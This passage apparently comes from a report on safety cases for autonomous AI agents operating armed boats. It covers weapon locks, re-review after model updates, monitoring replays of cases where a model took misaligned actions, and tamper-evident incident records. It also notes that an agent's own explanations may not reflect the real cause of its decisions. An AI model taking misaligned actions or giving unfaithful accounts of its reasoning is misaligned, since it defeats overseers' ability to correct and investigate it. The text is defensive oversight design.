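- The reason for the mission disappears, for example because of a ceasefire.

Supervisors can't act on these conditions during a silence, so the agents need simple versions that they can apply themselves. If a boat's lock reports a fault, the boat should disable its weapon and go home without asking for permission.

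### Review after a model changes

A safety case describes a particular version of the system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that many AI applications depend on models that an outside supplier can update without notice. The team in the strait is less exposed to this problem because it spends most of its time out of contact, so its models have to run on board and the commander can lock their versions before launch.

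The difficult case is a serious flaw engineers discover in the second week. If they send a corrected model and only half of the affected agents receive it, the team is running on four models, a combination nobody has tested. The updated agents can keep watching, but they should not jam until engineers have tested the new combination in simulation and a person has restored their permission.

A well-organised safety case shows which evidence an update has made obsolete. When the model changes, testers have to repeat the trials of identification, role drift and reporting, and the officers have to learn how the new model expresses confidence. The proof of the lock still holds if the lock hasn't changed. The count of successful missions restarts from zero, unless the reviewers have a good argument that the change couldn't have affected the result.

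Replaying past incidents is a useful first check. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system on a small set of cases in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. A replay covers only failures someone has already noticed, so it can't replace new trials. Reviewers should reopen the safety case when an opponent captures an agent, because the opponent can then study its software.

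### Records that must survive

If the team blinds a coastguard radar or attacks the wrong boat, investigators have to work out who or what caused it. They need at least these records:

- every order, approval and renewal, with its signature and time
- every use of a jammer or weapon, and every request that a lock refused
- the report that the officer saw, exactly as it appeared, and the time the officer had to read it
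- the model version, orders, memory and sensor data behind each of these actions
- any message that changed how the team identified a vessel, and which agent sent it

If each of the team's 400,000 steps produced five kilobytes of text, the full text record would be two gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Images need far more space, so agents may have to save only the ones they relied on for serious actions.

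Making sure the records survive is harder, because boats sink and opponents capture them. Each agent should copy its most important entries to several other agents and send them to headquarters in the next working window. Each entry should contain a code calculated from the previous entry, so investigators can detect most later changes or deletions. Agents should also encrypt the records so only headquarters can read them, in case an opponent recovers a boat.

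Investigators also need a copy of the exact model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then. Even with the same model and the same input, a replay may produce a different decision, so they should run it many times to estimate how likely the original decision was. The agent's own written explanation is weaker evidence, because it may not reflect the real cause.

Some mission records will be lost. If an agent used force and nobody can establish whether an officer approved it, reviewers should count the mission as a failure. Otherwise, a boat that fired without approval and then sank with its records would not count against the team in its safety statistics.
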